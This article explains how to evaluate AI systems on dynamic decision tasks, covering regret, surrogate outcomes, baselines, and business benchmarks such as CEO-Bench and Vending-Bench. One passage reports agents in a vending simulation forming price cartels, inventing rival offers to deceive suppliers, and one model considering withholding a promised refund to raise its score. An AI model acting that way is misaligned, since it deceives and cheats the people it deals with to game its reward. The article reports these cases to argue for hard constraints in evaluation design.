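# Measuring the Competence and Reliability of AI in Dynamic Decision Tasks

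## Why accuracy works for static tasks and breaks down for dynamic ones

A dynamic decision task is a series of linked decisions in which earlier actions and outside events change later situations. Examples include treating a patient over several days, controlling air traffic, fighting a forest fire and keeping a shop in stock. Developers now build AI systems for such tasks, and a hospital, regulator or buyer then has to judge whether the system decides well and will continue to do so. An evaluator can count right answers in a static task, such as reading a single X-ray, but a dynamic task usually has no list of right answers, so the evaluator has to measure something else.

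### A task with an answer key

Counting correct results can work well, as it does in breast cancer screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each scan, which is the standard practice. In the other group, an AI system decided whether each scan needed one reader or two and helped the readers find suspicious areas. Screening caught 80.5% of the cancers with AI and 73.8% without it. In both groups, the readers correctly cleared 98.5% of the women who had no cancer.

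Three facts about the task make these percentages usable. First, every scan has a right answer, because the woman either had a cancer or did not. Second, doctors eventually learn that answer by examining the women they call back and waiting to see whether the rest are diagnosed later. The Swedish researchers counted as missed any cancer that doctors diagnosed between two screening rounds or within two years of the last round. (Women in Sweden usually get an invitation every 18 to 24 months, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.) Third, a radiologist's reading does not affect whether the woman has cancer or what the next woman's scan shows. So the researchers can take the scans one at a time, in any order, and mark each reading right or wrong.

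Overall accuracy can mislead even here. The trial's rates imply that only about seven or eight women in a thousand had a cancer to find, so a reader who called every scan clear would be right more than 99% of the time. The researchers therefore reported one figure for women with cancer and another for women without.

The answer key is also less reliable than it looks. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, radiologists reviewed the scans of 46 women whose cancers had been found between screenings. They judged 17% to be clear misses, and in 41% they found nothing that a reader should have seen. The sample is small and the scans were three-dimensional, but presumably some cancers counted as misses in ordinary mammography were never visible on the scans either. In a randomised trial this affects both groups about equally, so the comparison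 between 80.5% and 73.8% is more reliable than either number alone.

### A sequence that still ends in an answer

Diagnosis looks more dynamic, since a doctor chooses which questions to ask and which tests to order before reaching a conclusion. In October 2026, Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* announced new results for MAI-DxO, a system in which a language model plays a panel of doctors who argue over a case. The system correctly diagnosed 83.2% of 304 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, compared with 36.1% for generalist physicians who could look things up. On 325 emergency cases, the figures were 80.3% and 46.8%, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing*.

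The method goes back to *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025). An AI system or a doctor starts with two or three sentences about a patient, and can then ask questions, order tests, or commit to a single final diagnosis. A language model called the gatekeeper holds the full case file and releases only what each request would have turned up in a clinic. Another language model compares the final diagnosis with the published one on a five-point scale, where 4 or more counts as correct. The researchers also add up what the visits and tests would have cost.

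The decisions come in a chain, and a bad early question makes the later decisions harder. But ordering a test changes what the doctor knows without changing the patient's condition. The disease stays the same throughout, the patient doesn't get worse while waiting for a slow test, and the case ends once the diagnosis is known, so the percentage of correct diagnoses is still a meaningful measure.

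However, the sequence makes evaluation harder, because both doctors and models kept asking for tests that the published cases never mention. At first the gatekeeper replied that the result was not available, but the researchers noticed that this revealed which lines of enquiry led nowhere, so they had the gatekeeper make up plausible results instead. Physicians reviewed 508 of its replies and flagged eight as possibly inappropriate. This is good evidence that the replies rarely leak the diagnosis, but weaker evidence that the invented findings match what the tests would have shown in the real patient, which nobody can now check. A decision maker who departs from the recorded case reaches situations for which no record exists, and dynamic tasks consist largely of such situations.

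The reference diagnoses contain errors. Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis* reports that clinicians reviewed 71 of the emergency cases and corrected the reference diagnosis in 13. It also notes that the protocol covers neither the safety of the treatment nor the later course of the illness. Adding those would leave most of the assessment without an answer key, because a patient's file can give the correct diagnosis but doesn't list the correct treatment decisions, such as the dose on day three.

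Software tests are in a similar middle position. In the SWE-bench benchmark, an AI agent fixes faults in real programs by editing several files, and automatic tests check the result. Kant (2025) argues in *Develop AI Agents for System Engineering in Factorio* that this remains a static evaluation however many steps it takes. Kant thinks even building a whole product from scratch would be a static task if the requirements never changed and the agent never had to keep the product running.

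### What makes a task dynamic

In 1962, the psychologist Ward Edwards distinguished dynamic decision tasks from static ones by three characteristics: reaching the goal takes a series of decisions, the decisions depend on one another, and the environment changes, partly by itself and partly because of what the decision maker does. Berndt Brehmer later emphasized that these decisions are made in real time. A fire commander, for example, has to choose when to act as well as what to do, because the fire spreads in the meantime. The review *In Search of Theories of Dynamic Decision Making* still uses Edwards's three characteristics, with real time added.

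Gonzalez (2014), in *Decision-Making*, describes the difference using terms from control engineering. In the open-loop view, a person sees the options with their probabilities and payoffs and chooses once. A standard example is a choice between 3 dollars for sure and an 80% chance of 4 dollars. In the closed-loop view, the options unfold over time. An action changes the environment, the person sees the result, and the next choice starts from there.

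Gonzalez also says that the great strength of research on one-off choices is its clear baseline. The gamble is worth 3.20 dollars on average, so an observer can say exactly who departs from the maximum and by how much. Researchers on dynamic tasks often lack such a baseline. In one simulated forest fire, participants frequently let their headquarters burn down. This is clearly bad play, but it is much harder to say what the best play would have been, and in most realistic tasks nobody can.

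### A shop with two days to run

The best play can still be worked out if the task is small enough. For example, suppose a shop sells a single product and is open for two days. Each morning the owner orders stock, which arrives at once. Demand each day is 0, 1 or 2 units, all equally likely. A unit costs 4 and sells for 10. A customer who finds the product out of stock buys elsewhere. A leftover unit can be sold the next day but is worthless after that.

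The vocabulary for the rest of the subject fits onto this shop:

- The *state* is everything about the present situation that matters for what happens next. Here that means the number of units left over and the number of days still to come. In most real tasks the decision maker sees only part of the state.
- A *policy* is a rule, learned or written, that says what to do in each situation. "Order 1 if the shelf is empty, otherwise nothing" is a policy.
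- The *return* is the total reward or cost collected over one run of the task. With daily profits r₁ and r₂, the return is G = r₁ + r₂.
- The *value* of a policy π is the average return it would earn over many runs, written V(π) = E[G].
- The *optimal policy* π* is the one with the highest value among the policies that use only information available at the time. An owner who could foresee demand would do better still, but no real owner can.
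- *Regret* is the value lost by following a policy instead of a stated comparison policy, usually the optimal one: V(π*) − V(π).

Suppose first that the shop opens for only one day. An owner who orders 1 unit sells it two times out of three and earns 10 × 2/3 − 4 = 2.67 on average. An owner who orders 2 sells one unit on average and earns 10 − 8 = 2.00, so ordering 1 is best.

With two days, the calculation starts on the last day and works backwards. On the last morning, an owner with an empty shelf should order 1, as before, and expects 2.67. An owner with one unit left should order nothing and expects 6.67, since ordering another would lower that to 6.00. An owner with two units left should also order nothing and expects 10.

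Now the first morning. Ordering 1 earns 2.67 that day, and leaves one unit over a third of the time:

2.67 + 1/3 × 6.67 + 2/3 × 2.67 = 6.67

Ordering 2 earns only 2.00 that day, but leaves two, one or no units over with equal chance:

2.00 + 1/3 × (10 + 6.67 + 2.67) = 8.44

Ordering 3 units would be worth 6.89, and ordering none would be worth 2.67. The optimal policy therefore starts by ordering 2, and an owner who starts by ordering 1 has a regret of 1.78. A unit that doesn't sell today can still sell tomorrow, so a large first order costs less than the first day alone would suggest.

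An evaluator who used accuracy would rank the two owners in the wrong order. Suppose the evaluator compares each morning's order with the best order for that day alone. The owner who starts with 1 is right every time and scores 100%. The owner who starts with 2 is wrong every first morning and scores 50%, but earns 27% more.

The natural alternative, looking at results instead of answers, has its own problem. Demand over the two days can follow nine equally likely sequences. The table gives each policy's return in each sequence, assuming the best possible order on the second morning.

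| Demand on day 1 | Demand on day 2 | Return, ordering 1 first | Return, ordering 2 first | Higher return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −4 | −8 | 1 first |
| 0 | 1 | 6 | 2 | 1 first |
| 0 | 2 | 6 | 12 | 2 first |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | tie |
| 1 | 1 | 12 | 12 | tie |
| 1 | 2 | 12 | 12 | tie |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 8 | 2 first |
| 2 | 1 | 12 | 18 | 2 first |
| 2 | 2 | 12 | 18 | 2 first |
| Average | | 6.67 | 8.44 | 2 first |

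The worse policy earns more than the better one in two sequences, the same in three and less in four. An owner who orders 2 makes the right decision, even if no customers then come and the owner loses 8.

That comparison is also easier than a real one, because both policies face the same customers. A real evaluator sees one policy in one shop or week and the other in a different shop or week. If the two policies face independent demand, there are 81 combinations. The better policy comes out ahead in 40 of them, less than half, while the worse one wins 25 and the remaining 16 are ties. Even in this simple shop, with one product and three levels of demand, the evaluator would need about 120 two-day runs of each policy before the true gap of 1.78 was twice its standard error (the typical size of the chance error in such a comparison).

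The table also shows the difference between competence and reliability, which people often confuse. *Competence* is how good a policy's decisions are on average for the stated objective, and the owner who starts with 2 has the more competent policy. *Reliability* is how steadily a system performs across repeated runs and changed conditions, and how rare, foreseeable and limited its failures are. The ranking on reliability is less clear. Each policy loses money in one sequence out of nine, but the more competent one loses twice as much. A shop that could not survive a loss of 8 might sensibly choose the policy with the lower average.

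### Why nobody may know the best policy

The shop has a known optimum because it is tiny, its rules give every probability, and profit is the only goal. Real tasks usually lack at least one of these features.

The most obvious obstacle is the number of possible states, because the backward calculation must find a best action for each one. A shop with fifty products and 0 to 10 units of each on the shelf has 11⁵⁰ possible stock situations, or about 10⁵². Adding products quickly makes the calculation infeasible, while adding days lengthens it much less. If the owner sees only part of the state, the calculation is even harder because the best order may depend on everything the owner has seen so far. When researchers cannot find the optimum, they can sometimes still put limits on how good it could be.

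A faster computer would not help an owner who is wrong about causes and effects. Suppose the shop is on a quieter street than the owner believes, where 70% of days bring no customer and the other 30% split evenly between demand for one unit and for two. Ordering 1 first is then worth 1.10 and ordering 2 first is worth 0.10, again with the best second order in each case, so the policy that was optimal in the earlier calculation is now the wrong one. The owner could easily make this mistake, because about one time in six, five days on the quiet street would include no more than two empty ones, much as on the busier street. The problem is harder in medicine, because doctors see what followed the treatment they gave but never what the other treatment would have done for the same patient on the same day.

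People may also disagree about what the task is for. In the 2025 tests, Nori and colleagues ran one configuration of MAI-DxO that diagnosed 79.9% of cases correctly at an estimated $2,397 per case, and another that diagnosed 85.5% correctly at $7,184. Each additional correct diagnosis from the more expensive configuration costs roughly $85,000. Whether that makes it the better policy depends on what a correct diagnosis is worth. A patient, a hospital and an insurer could each give a different answer without any of them making an error, so the optimal policy is undefined until someone specifies the objective.

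### Five obstacles

An evaluator of a dynamic task therefore faces five obstacles, and the methods that replace accuracy are largely attempts to overcome or avoid one or more of them.

An evaluator can't label a single decision right or wrong without knowing the best policy from that point on. The shop's first order had a label only because the whole task was small enough to solve. Without labels, an evaluator usually has to compare whole policies or look for faults that are obvious whatever the best policy is, such as the burning headquarters.

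Chance can make good decisions fail and bad ones succeed, as in two of the nine sequences. Averaging over many runs corrects for this, but many runs are often unavailable. A company launches a product once, and a hospital sees only a handful of patients with a rare disease each year. Asking experts to judge the decisions directly avoids some of the noise, although people who know how a case turned out tend to let the outcome influence their judgement.

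**Delayed effects.** An evaluator who measured only the first day in the shop would report 2.67 against 2.00 and recommend the wrong policy, because the benefit of the larger order arrives on day two. Delays also mislead people doing the task. In the beer distribution game, a classroom simulation of a supply chain, players who are running low keep increasing their orders because their earlier ones have not yet arrived, and later have far too much stock.

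In a dynamic task, decisions change later situations. An owner who always starts with 1 never begins the second day with two units left, so that owner's records contain no evidence of how anyone, human or machine, would handle two leftover units. It therefore matters whether a test is *open-loop*, scoring decisions on recorded situations without letting them change what comes next, or *closed-loop*, where the system's own decisions produce the situations it meets. A system can agree with the recorded human decisions almost everywhere and still do badly when it runs by itself, because small errors can lead it step by step into situations that the records do not cover.

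The environment of a dynamic task can change. Customers move away, a new drug comes in, or a competitor cuts its prices. This is called *drift*, a change over time in the situations a system meets or in what its actions cause. If the busy street becomes like the quiet one, ordering 2 first goes from the better policy to the worse, and an evaluation that was correct last spring now leads to the wrong choice. Drift also makes it harder to reduce the effect of chance by collecting more runs, because by the time an evaluator has 120, the early ones may no longer reflect current conditions on the street.

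## Choosing the outcome, the time horizon and the comparison

Without an answer key, an evaluator has to compare returns. This first requires deciding whose goals the return measures, what the system must never do, how long a run lasts and which other policy the system has to beat. Any of these choices can change which of two systems ranks higher.

### Whose objective, and what is off limits

In the two-day shop, ordering 2 units on the first morning earns 8.44 on average and leaves an average of 0.56 worthless units at the end. Ordering 1 earns 6.67 and leaves 0.33. If each unsold unit costs 9 to dispose of and the town pays, the owner still prefers to order 2. An evaluator who also counts the town's money, and assumes the second order is chosen to maximize the combined total, values ordering 1 first at 3.89 and ordering 2 first at 3.56. For this evaluator, ordering 1 first is better whenever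 disposal costs more than 8 a unit.

The same question comes up in real businesses. In *Vending-Bench*, a talk about AI agents that run businesses, Petersson (2026) described a San Francisco store managed by Claude models. Between early March and late June 2026, the store took in $17,194, and running the models cost $15,744. Leaving that cost out of the profit calculation would make the store's finances look much better.

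Evaluations should rule out some conduct entirely rather than penalize it in the score. Petersson's company, Andon Labs, also runs a simulated vending-machine business and scores agents only on the money they have at the end. Agents in these simulations formed price cartels and told suppliers about cheaper rival offers that did not exist. Claude Opus 4.6 promised a customer a $3.50 refund, then considered skipping the payment, which would have raised its score by $3.50. An evaluator could subtract a penalty for each lie, but a sufficiently profitable lie would still raise the score, whereas a constraint would rule out the policy no matter how much it earned.

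An absolute ban works only for acts that the system controls, such as making false statements to customers. Bad luck can cause outcomes like bankruptcy or a patient's death even under the best policy, so the evaluator has to set a tolerable frequency for them, for example by choosing the policy with the highest value among those that go bankrupt in at most 1% of runs.

### How far ahead to look

The benchmark *CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, June 2026) shows how much the length of a run matters. It puts an AI agent in charge of a simulated software company for 500 days, starting with $1M and no customers. The agent writes code to query the company's databases, set prices, buy advertising, fund development and negotiate with large clients. It cannot see how satisfied customers are or what they would pay, and both change as competitors improve their products and the economy changes. The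 score is the cash left on the last day, but if cash falls below zero, the company is bankrupt and the run ends.

Stopping an evaluation early can understate or overstate a system's performance. Claude Fable 5 had the best run of any model, ending with $12.6M, but spending had reduced its funds to about $626,000 by day 30. An evaluator who stopped then would have ranked it below a company that had left its money in the bank. GPT-5.5 reached $6.58M partway through a run, but its best completed run ended with $33,000.

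The end date also affects how an agent should play. GPT-5.6 Sol had no customers left by day 420 of its best run and finished with $11.3M, while Claude Fable 5 kept customers into the final week. Only cash counts, so a company with no customers scores the same as one that has customers and an equal bank balance. Over 600 days, the two models would presumably have finished further apart. An evaluator who cares about what happens after the last day can lengthen the run or add an estimate of the remaining customers' value, though that estimate introduces its own errors.

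Chen and colleagues also ran a 50-day version, telling the models to maximise cash over the shorter period. None finished above its starting balance, which the researchers interpreted as weakness even at short-term goals. The result partly supports this, since the models lost money that an idle company would mostly have kept. But spending in this simulator takes a long time to pay back, so the best possible 50-day result may be only slightly above $1M. Measuring how much the models could have earned would require running a good policy over the same 50 days.

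An evaluator can give later rewards less weight instead of cutting them off. The return becomes G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where γ (the discount factor) lies between 0 and 1. In the shop, ordering 2 first still ranks higher unless γ falls below 0.27, so almost anyone would agree on the ranking. Publishing such switching points is useful because readers who weigh later rewards differently from the evaluator can check whether the result still holds for them.

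### Outcomes that arrive too late

Sometimes the right horizon is longer than anyone can wait. A hospital that wants to know about survival after five years cannot delay every decision for five years. It may use a *surrogate outcome*, an early measurement in place of the late one. Susan Athey, Raj Chetty, Guido Imbens and Hyunseung Kang proposed a way to combine several early measurements in *The Surrogate Index* (2019):

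1. Assign people at random to the new policy or the old one, and record the early measures S after a short time.
2. Find older records that contain both the early measures and the late outcome Y. Nobody in these records needs to have experienced the new policy.
3. Use the older records to estimate the average late outcome for each combination of early measures, h(s) = E[Y | S = s]. This prediction is the surrogate index.
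4. Compute the index for everyone in the experiment. The average under the new policy minus the average under the old one is the estimated long-term effect.

The four economists tested the method on a Californian job-training programme with nine years of follow-up. Employment in the first year and a half was enough to estimate the programme's effect on average employment over all nine years.

Besides random assignment, the method needs two assumptions. First, the link between early measures and the late outcome must be the same now as in the older records, an assumption that drift can violate. Second, the action must affect the late outcome only through the early measures, so once a person's early measures are known, also knowing which policy that person had should not improve the prediction.

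The shop satisfies this second assumption if the early measure is the stock left after day one. An owner with two leftover units expects a second-day profit of 10, regardless of why they were left over. Adding the predicted second-day profit to the first day's profit gives exactly the right values, 8.44 and 6.67. The method works here because the first day affects the second only through leftover stock. In general, a good surrogate has to capture everything in the state that affects later outcomes.

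The assumption fails in the following case. A subscription company wants to know two-year revenue per customer and uses renewal after the first month as its early measure. In its older records, customers who renewed brought in $200 and those who didn't brought in $20. Under the old policy, 50% of customers renew, and a new AI policy raises this to 60%.

- Old policy: 0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × 20 = $110
- New policy, predicted: 0.6 × 200 + 0.4 × 20 = $128

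The index predicts a gain of $18 per customer. But suppose the AI won the extra renewals with steep discounts, so that people who renew under the new policy pay less, leave sooner and bring in only $150 on average. The new policy is then worth 0.6 × 150 + 0.4 × 20 = $98 per customer, $12 less than under the old policy. The discounts reduce the revenue from each customer who renews, which the renewal figure doesn't measure.

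For example, doctors used to prescribe certain drugs after a heart attack because they suppressed irregular heartbeats, a warning sign of sudden death. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial published results on two of these drugs in 1991. The drugs suppressed the irregular beats, but 63 patients taking them died, compared with 26 in a placebo group of similar size.

In dynamic tasks, the policy keeps acting after the evaluator has taken the early measures. If the new policy handles the second year differently from the staff in the older records, the evaluator cannot use those records to predict how the second year will go. The index then estimates the value of using the new policy for the early period and returning to the old practice afterwards. One way to catch this error is to predict an earlier outcome, such as revenue at six months, and compare the prediction with the actual result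 before trusting the two-year figure.

### What to compare against

A return of $12.6M means little by itself. Evaluators usually give it meaning by placing it between the values of two *reference policies*, known policies that mark a low and a high point:

score = (V(π) − V(low)) / (V(high) − V(low))

Doing nothing can be a strong baseline when actions cost money or can cause harm. In CEO-Bench, it would leave a model with roughly the starting balance of $1M, or slightly less because the simulator charges for server capacity every day. Of the 16 models that Chen and colleagues tested, 13 ended even their best run below $1M. Comparing the models only with each other would hide this, because one of those 13 could still have ranked fourth.

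Random play is a useful lower reference point in games, where doing nothing may be impossible or meaningless. Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind used it for 49 Atari games in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (2015), setting random play at 0% and a professional games tester at 100%. Their system scored 2,539% at Video Pinball, where the raw scores were 16,257 for random play, 17,298 for the tester and 42,684 for the system. The percentage is so high because the formula divides the system's lead over random play by the tester's lead, which was only 1,041 points.

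A tuned simple rule is usually the most informative of the easy-to-run baselines. If three lines of code do as well as a large model, either the task doesn't require the model or the model is performing badly. The comparison depends heavily on how much the rule was tuned.

For a purchase, the most important comparison is often with current human practice, because that is what the buyer would replace. The staff and the system need to face the same conditions, which rarely happens when one period is compared with the next. Petersson's talk gives an example with two AI managers. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost about $6,000, before fixed costs, running a café in Stockholm. GPT-5.5 then took over and seemed to do better. But Gemini had managed the opening months, when newspaper coverage brought unusual demand, so the profit curve cannot show how much of the apparent improvement came from the change of manager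 rather than the change in conditions.

The best system known so far defines the state of the art, but it may still not be good enough. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026) observe in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* that machine-learning research mostly compares models with one another, whereas someone deploying a system needs to know whether it suits the intended use.

### Simple rules in unstable worlds

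The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argues in *How to Stay Smart in a Smart World* (2022) that complex algorithms do best in well-defined, stable situations with plenty of data, and that simple rules can match or beat them elsewhere. He calls this the "stable-world principle". The statistical argument is that a complex method has to estimate many quantities from past data. Each estimate adds error, and if conditions change, part of what the method learned no longer applies. A simple rule has consistent errors of its own, but less estimation error because it has little to estimate.

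Google Flu Trends tried to estimate the current rate of flu-like illness from people's searches. In *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence* (2022), Gigerenzer and three co-authors compared it with a rule that repeats the latest official figure, which is about two weeks old. Between 2007 and 2015, the rule's error was roughly half that of Google Flu Trends. In *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* (2009), Victor DeMiguel, Lorenzo Garlappi and Raman Uppal tested 14 methods of choosing an investment portfolio on seven sets of data. None consistently beat dividing the money equally. They estimated that a standard optimiser would need about 3,000 months of data before it reliably did better with 25 assets.

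Mark Kritzman, Sébastien Page and David Turkington replied in *In Defense of Optimization* (2010) that the optimisers had failed because researchers fed them returns from short recent periods. Optimised portfolios beat equal division when they used more sensible estimates of expected returns. David Lazer and colleagues had already shown in *The Parable of Google Flu* (2014) that combining the flu search data with the delayed official figures worked better than using either alone. Paula Parpart, Matt Jones and Bradley Love made a more general objection in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors* (2018). They proved that two popular simple rules are extreme cases of a family of statistical methods that has ordinary regression at the other end. In their simulations, the best methods were in between, and gave information less weight instead of ignoring it.

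These replies don't undermine the practical advice to always include a simple rule in the comparison, but they weaken the stronger idea that ignoring information is itself an advantage. The principle also needs a way to measure instability beforehand. Otherwise, people can call any world unstable after a simple rule has won in it. Forecasting flu doesn't change the flu, so applying this evidence to dynamic tasks requires some caution.

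### One run, 80% or 0.6%

CEO-Bench looks like a test of Gigerenzer's principle, because its market keeps shifting and a simple rule beat every model. The rule keeps prices fixed, spends $6,000 a day on improving the product for one customer group, and from day 20 spends $750 a day on advertising to that group. Each week, it adjusts server capacity to recent use. The rule ended with $15.8M, and Claude Fable 5's best run reached 80% of that.

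But the rule had advantages the models lacked. Chen and colleagues tried 24 versions of it, combining two price lists, two choices of target group, three levels of spending and two cash reserves, and reported the best. All the versions and the models ran on random seed 42, a number that fixes the simulator's chance events. In effect, the rule's designers had played the same 500 days 24 times before choosing, so the market was much more stable for the rule than for the models. The rule also placed its advertising using the simulator's table of which channel works best for each group, while the models had to infer this from sales records.

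So the result is weak evidence for the stable-world principle. It does show that a simple, fixed plan could earn $15.8M in this market, so the models' losses weren't inevitable. A fairer comparison would involve choosing the rule on some seeds, testing it on others, and requiring it to identify the best channel from the data. If the rule's lead then grew as the simulated competitors became stronger, that would be good evidence for Gigerenzer's principle.

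The models' figures have been selected as well. Each model played three times, and its headline result is the best of the three. This favours erratic systems. Imagine one policy that always ends with $4M and another that ends with $10M a quarter of the time and otherwise goes bankrupt. The erratic one averages $2.5M, but its best result in three attempts averages $5.8M, so a best-of-three table would usually reward the worse policy. Counting bankruptcy as zero, the published results put limits on what the models earned on average:

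| Policy | Bankrupt runs | Best run | Average of three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 of 3 | $12.6M | $4.2M to $8.4M |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2 of 3 | $11.3M | $3.8M |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1 of 3 | $2.4M | $0.8M to $1.6M |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 0 of 3 | $0.37M | $0.12M to $0.37M |
| Tuned simple rule | 0 of 1 | $15.8M | not applicable |

On average, Claude Fable 5 earned between 27% and 53% of what the rule did, well below 80%. The reported survival times imply that its failed run went bankrupt around day 385, after more than a year of apparently viable management. For an owner who could not accept bankruptcy, Qwen 3.7 Max would rank first among these four models, even though it lost most of the starting money. Three runs are too few to estimate how often any of these models fails, and because all three used the same seed, they don't test how the models would cope with a different market.

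At the other extreme, the researchers loosely estimate that the most anyone could earn is $2.2B, and the same $12.6M is 0.6% of that. They assumed that the company wins all 26 customer groups at the highest price each would pay and keeps them to the end, which gives $6.69B in revenue. Subtracting $2.16B in costs and adding the starting cash leaves about $4.53B, which they multiplied by 0.49 to allow for slow negotiations, late customers and support problems.

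The 0.49 is a judgement, so the result is not a mathematical upper bound like those computed for some tasks. The result is also probably far out of reach, because the plan behind it starts ten research projects on day 1 at a total cost of $9.2M, when the company has $1M in the bank. Chen and colleagues present the figure as a rough guide to the room for improvement and caution that they have not demonstrated a strategy that reaches it. Dividing scores by this figure makes every policy look hopeless, including the rule, which reaches 0.7%.

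A model's score also depends on the software around it, which controls what the model sees, what it remembers and how often it acts. Chen and colleagues wrote a minimal program that clears the model's working memory every simulated week but keeps a notes file that the model can edit. They also ran Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code and GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, two widely used products for programmers. Both models took far fewer steps per simulated day and earned less than in the minimal program. The researchers suspect that the products' built-in instructions, which were written for software engineering, caused this. The $12.6M result is for one model in one program, and a company that uses the model in other software could get quite different results.

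### A different simulated business

Andon Labs' current vending-machine test, Vending-Bench 2, uses a different high point. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 in the simulated year that the test covers. The agent starts with $500 and runs the machine for that year, dealing with dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and refund requests. Epoch AI, a research group that republishes the scores, says each one is an average over five runs, which avoids the selection problem in CEO-Bench.

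Chen and colleagues report that Claude Fable 5 averaged about $5,700 at its high reasoning setting, or 9% of the estimated $63,000 that good play would earn. In the mid-2026 results that Petersson showed, Claude Opus 4.7 came first, followed by GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.5, on a chart whose scale ends at $10,000, or 16% of the estimate. The $63,000 estimate is less solid than a record of people actually playing, but it describes something a person might plausibly do, which makes it a better yardstick than $2.2B.

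The two benchmarks also rank the models differently. Claude Opus 4.7 leads Vending-Bench 2, but its best CEO-Bench run ended with about $71,000 of the original $1M. Claude Fable 5 leads CEO-Bench but trails on Vending-Bench 2. Chen and colleagues note that an agent in Vending-Bench 2 can grow steadily once it has found good suppliers and products, while the company in CEO-Bench has to spend heavily long before it earns the money back. Claude Opus 4.7's notes from CEO-Bench show that it cut spending and protected its cash early on, a habit that probably does less harm in a vending business. The settings and surrounding software also differed, so the reversal has more than one possible cause. Still, a buyer shouldn't treat either ranking as a measure of general business ability.

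### Declaring accuracy when no accuracy figure exists

These choices will soon have legal consequences in the European Union. Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy" and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Developers must state the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. High-risk systems include those used in recruitment, credit scoring and critical infrastructure, as well as AI in regulated products such as many medical devices.

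None of this applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed Article 15, without changing its wording, to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The original date for the listed uses was 2 August 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) says the new dates are fixed even if the technical standards are late.

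In its 2025 request for technical standards, the European Commission defined accuracy as the system's capability to perform the task for which it was designed, and described statistical accuracy as only one possible metric. A well-chosen comparison of returns could therefore count as a measure of accuracy for a system that treats patients over several weeks. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found no adopted standard, guideline or court ruling on what level of accuracy is appropriate, and they expect the coming standards to regulate procedure and leave the value judgements to developers. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* page lists a separate European standard on accuracy that only began in August 2026.

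The Act's wording, as quoted by Davenport, in *Natural Language Processing, Standardisation, and the EU AI Act*, also covers the level of accuracy that users can expect and any foreseeable circumstances that may affect it. For a system that adjusts insulin doses in hospital, a developer might declare something like this (the numbers are invented):

> In 2,000 simulated 14-day stays, patients' blood sugar was in the target range 71% of the time on average, compared with 66% under the hospital's written protocol in the same stays. In the worst tenth of stays, the figure was below 52%. Dangerously low blood sugar occurred in 0.4% of stays, below the limit of 0.5% set before testing. The tests did not include patients with kidney failure.

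This declaration specifies the outcome, the horizon, the reference policy and a constraint, and an outsider could challenge each of them. The developer would also have to explain in the technical documentation why these metrics suit the system, and give results for the relevant groups of patients. The declaration's reliability still depends on the simulator's. Also, 71% may be far below what the best possible policy would achieve.

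## Bounding the distance to an unknown best policy

An evaluator can sometimes calculate an upper bound on the result that any policy could achieve. The insulin system's 71% is then below the best achievable figure by at most the difference between 71% and that bound. Comparing the system with the hospital's protocol does not show how large this shortfall could be.

### Regret in steady and changing conditions

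The regret V(π*) − V(π) describes a single fixed policy. But many systems keep learning while they work, so their policy differs from run to run and the losses add up. If a system uses policy πₖ in run k, its total regret is the sum over all runs:

R = Σₖ [V(π*) − V(πₖ)]

This formula assumes that conditions stay the same. If they change, the value of each policy changes too, and so may the best policy. Writing Vₖ for value under the conditions of run k, and πₖ* for the best policy under those conditions, the *dynamic regret* is

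D = Σₖ [Vₖ(πₖ*) − Vₖ(πₖ)]

Some researchers instead compare a system with the best single policy it could have followed throughout, even when conditions change. The result can differ greatly from dynamic regret. Suppose the two-day shop runs 100 times, first 50 times on the busy street and then 50 times on the quiet one. The owner follows the busy street's optimal policy throughout, ordering 2 units on the first morning and 1 on the second if the shelf is empty. On the quiet street, this policy loses 0.05 per run on average, while the best policy there earns 1.10. The dynamic regret is therefore 50 × 1.15 = 57.50. But no other single policy would have earned more over the 100 runs, so the regret against the best fixed policy is zero. Reporting only the zero would hide that the owner lost money on average for half the period.

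Dynamic regret is also a harsh standard, because it compares the owner with someone who knows at once that the street has become quiet. A real owner would need some days of poor sales to notice, so part of the 57.50 was unavoidable.

All these formulas contain the value of an optimal policy, which is exactly what an evaluator of a realistic task doesn't have. The way round is to trap that value between two numbers. Any policy that uses only information available at the time earns at most V(π*), so the best such policy found so far, π′, gives a lower limit. If the evaluator can also find a number B that V(π*) cannot exceed, then

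V(π′) − V(π) ≤ regret of π ≤ B − V(π)

Running policies in a simulator supplies the left side. The right side takes more ingenuity.

### What foresight would earn

One way to get B is to make the problem easier. Giving the decision maker an advantage can only raise the best achievable value or leave it unchanged, and the evaluator may be able to solve the easier problem. The most common advantage is knowledge of the future.

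Let ω stand for everything that chance will decide during a run, such as the demand on each day. A decision maker who knows ω can pick the best sequence of actions a for that particular run. The average result is the *perfect-information bound*:

B = E[max over a of G(a, ω)]

To estimate it, an evaluator repeatedly draws a random ω and finds the best actions with hindsight. Each of these problems contains no uncertainty, so it is often far easier than the original.

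In the shop, an owner who knows the demand in advance orders exactly as many units as customers will buy and earns 6 on each. Customers want two units on average over the two days, so the bound is 12.00. The policy that orders 1 first earns 6.67, which is 5.33 below the bound. The optimal policy earns 8.44, so 1.78 of that gap is regret and the other 3.56 is looseness in the bound. Measured against the bound, even the optimal policy appears to fall short by 30%.

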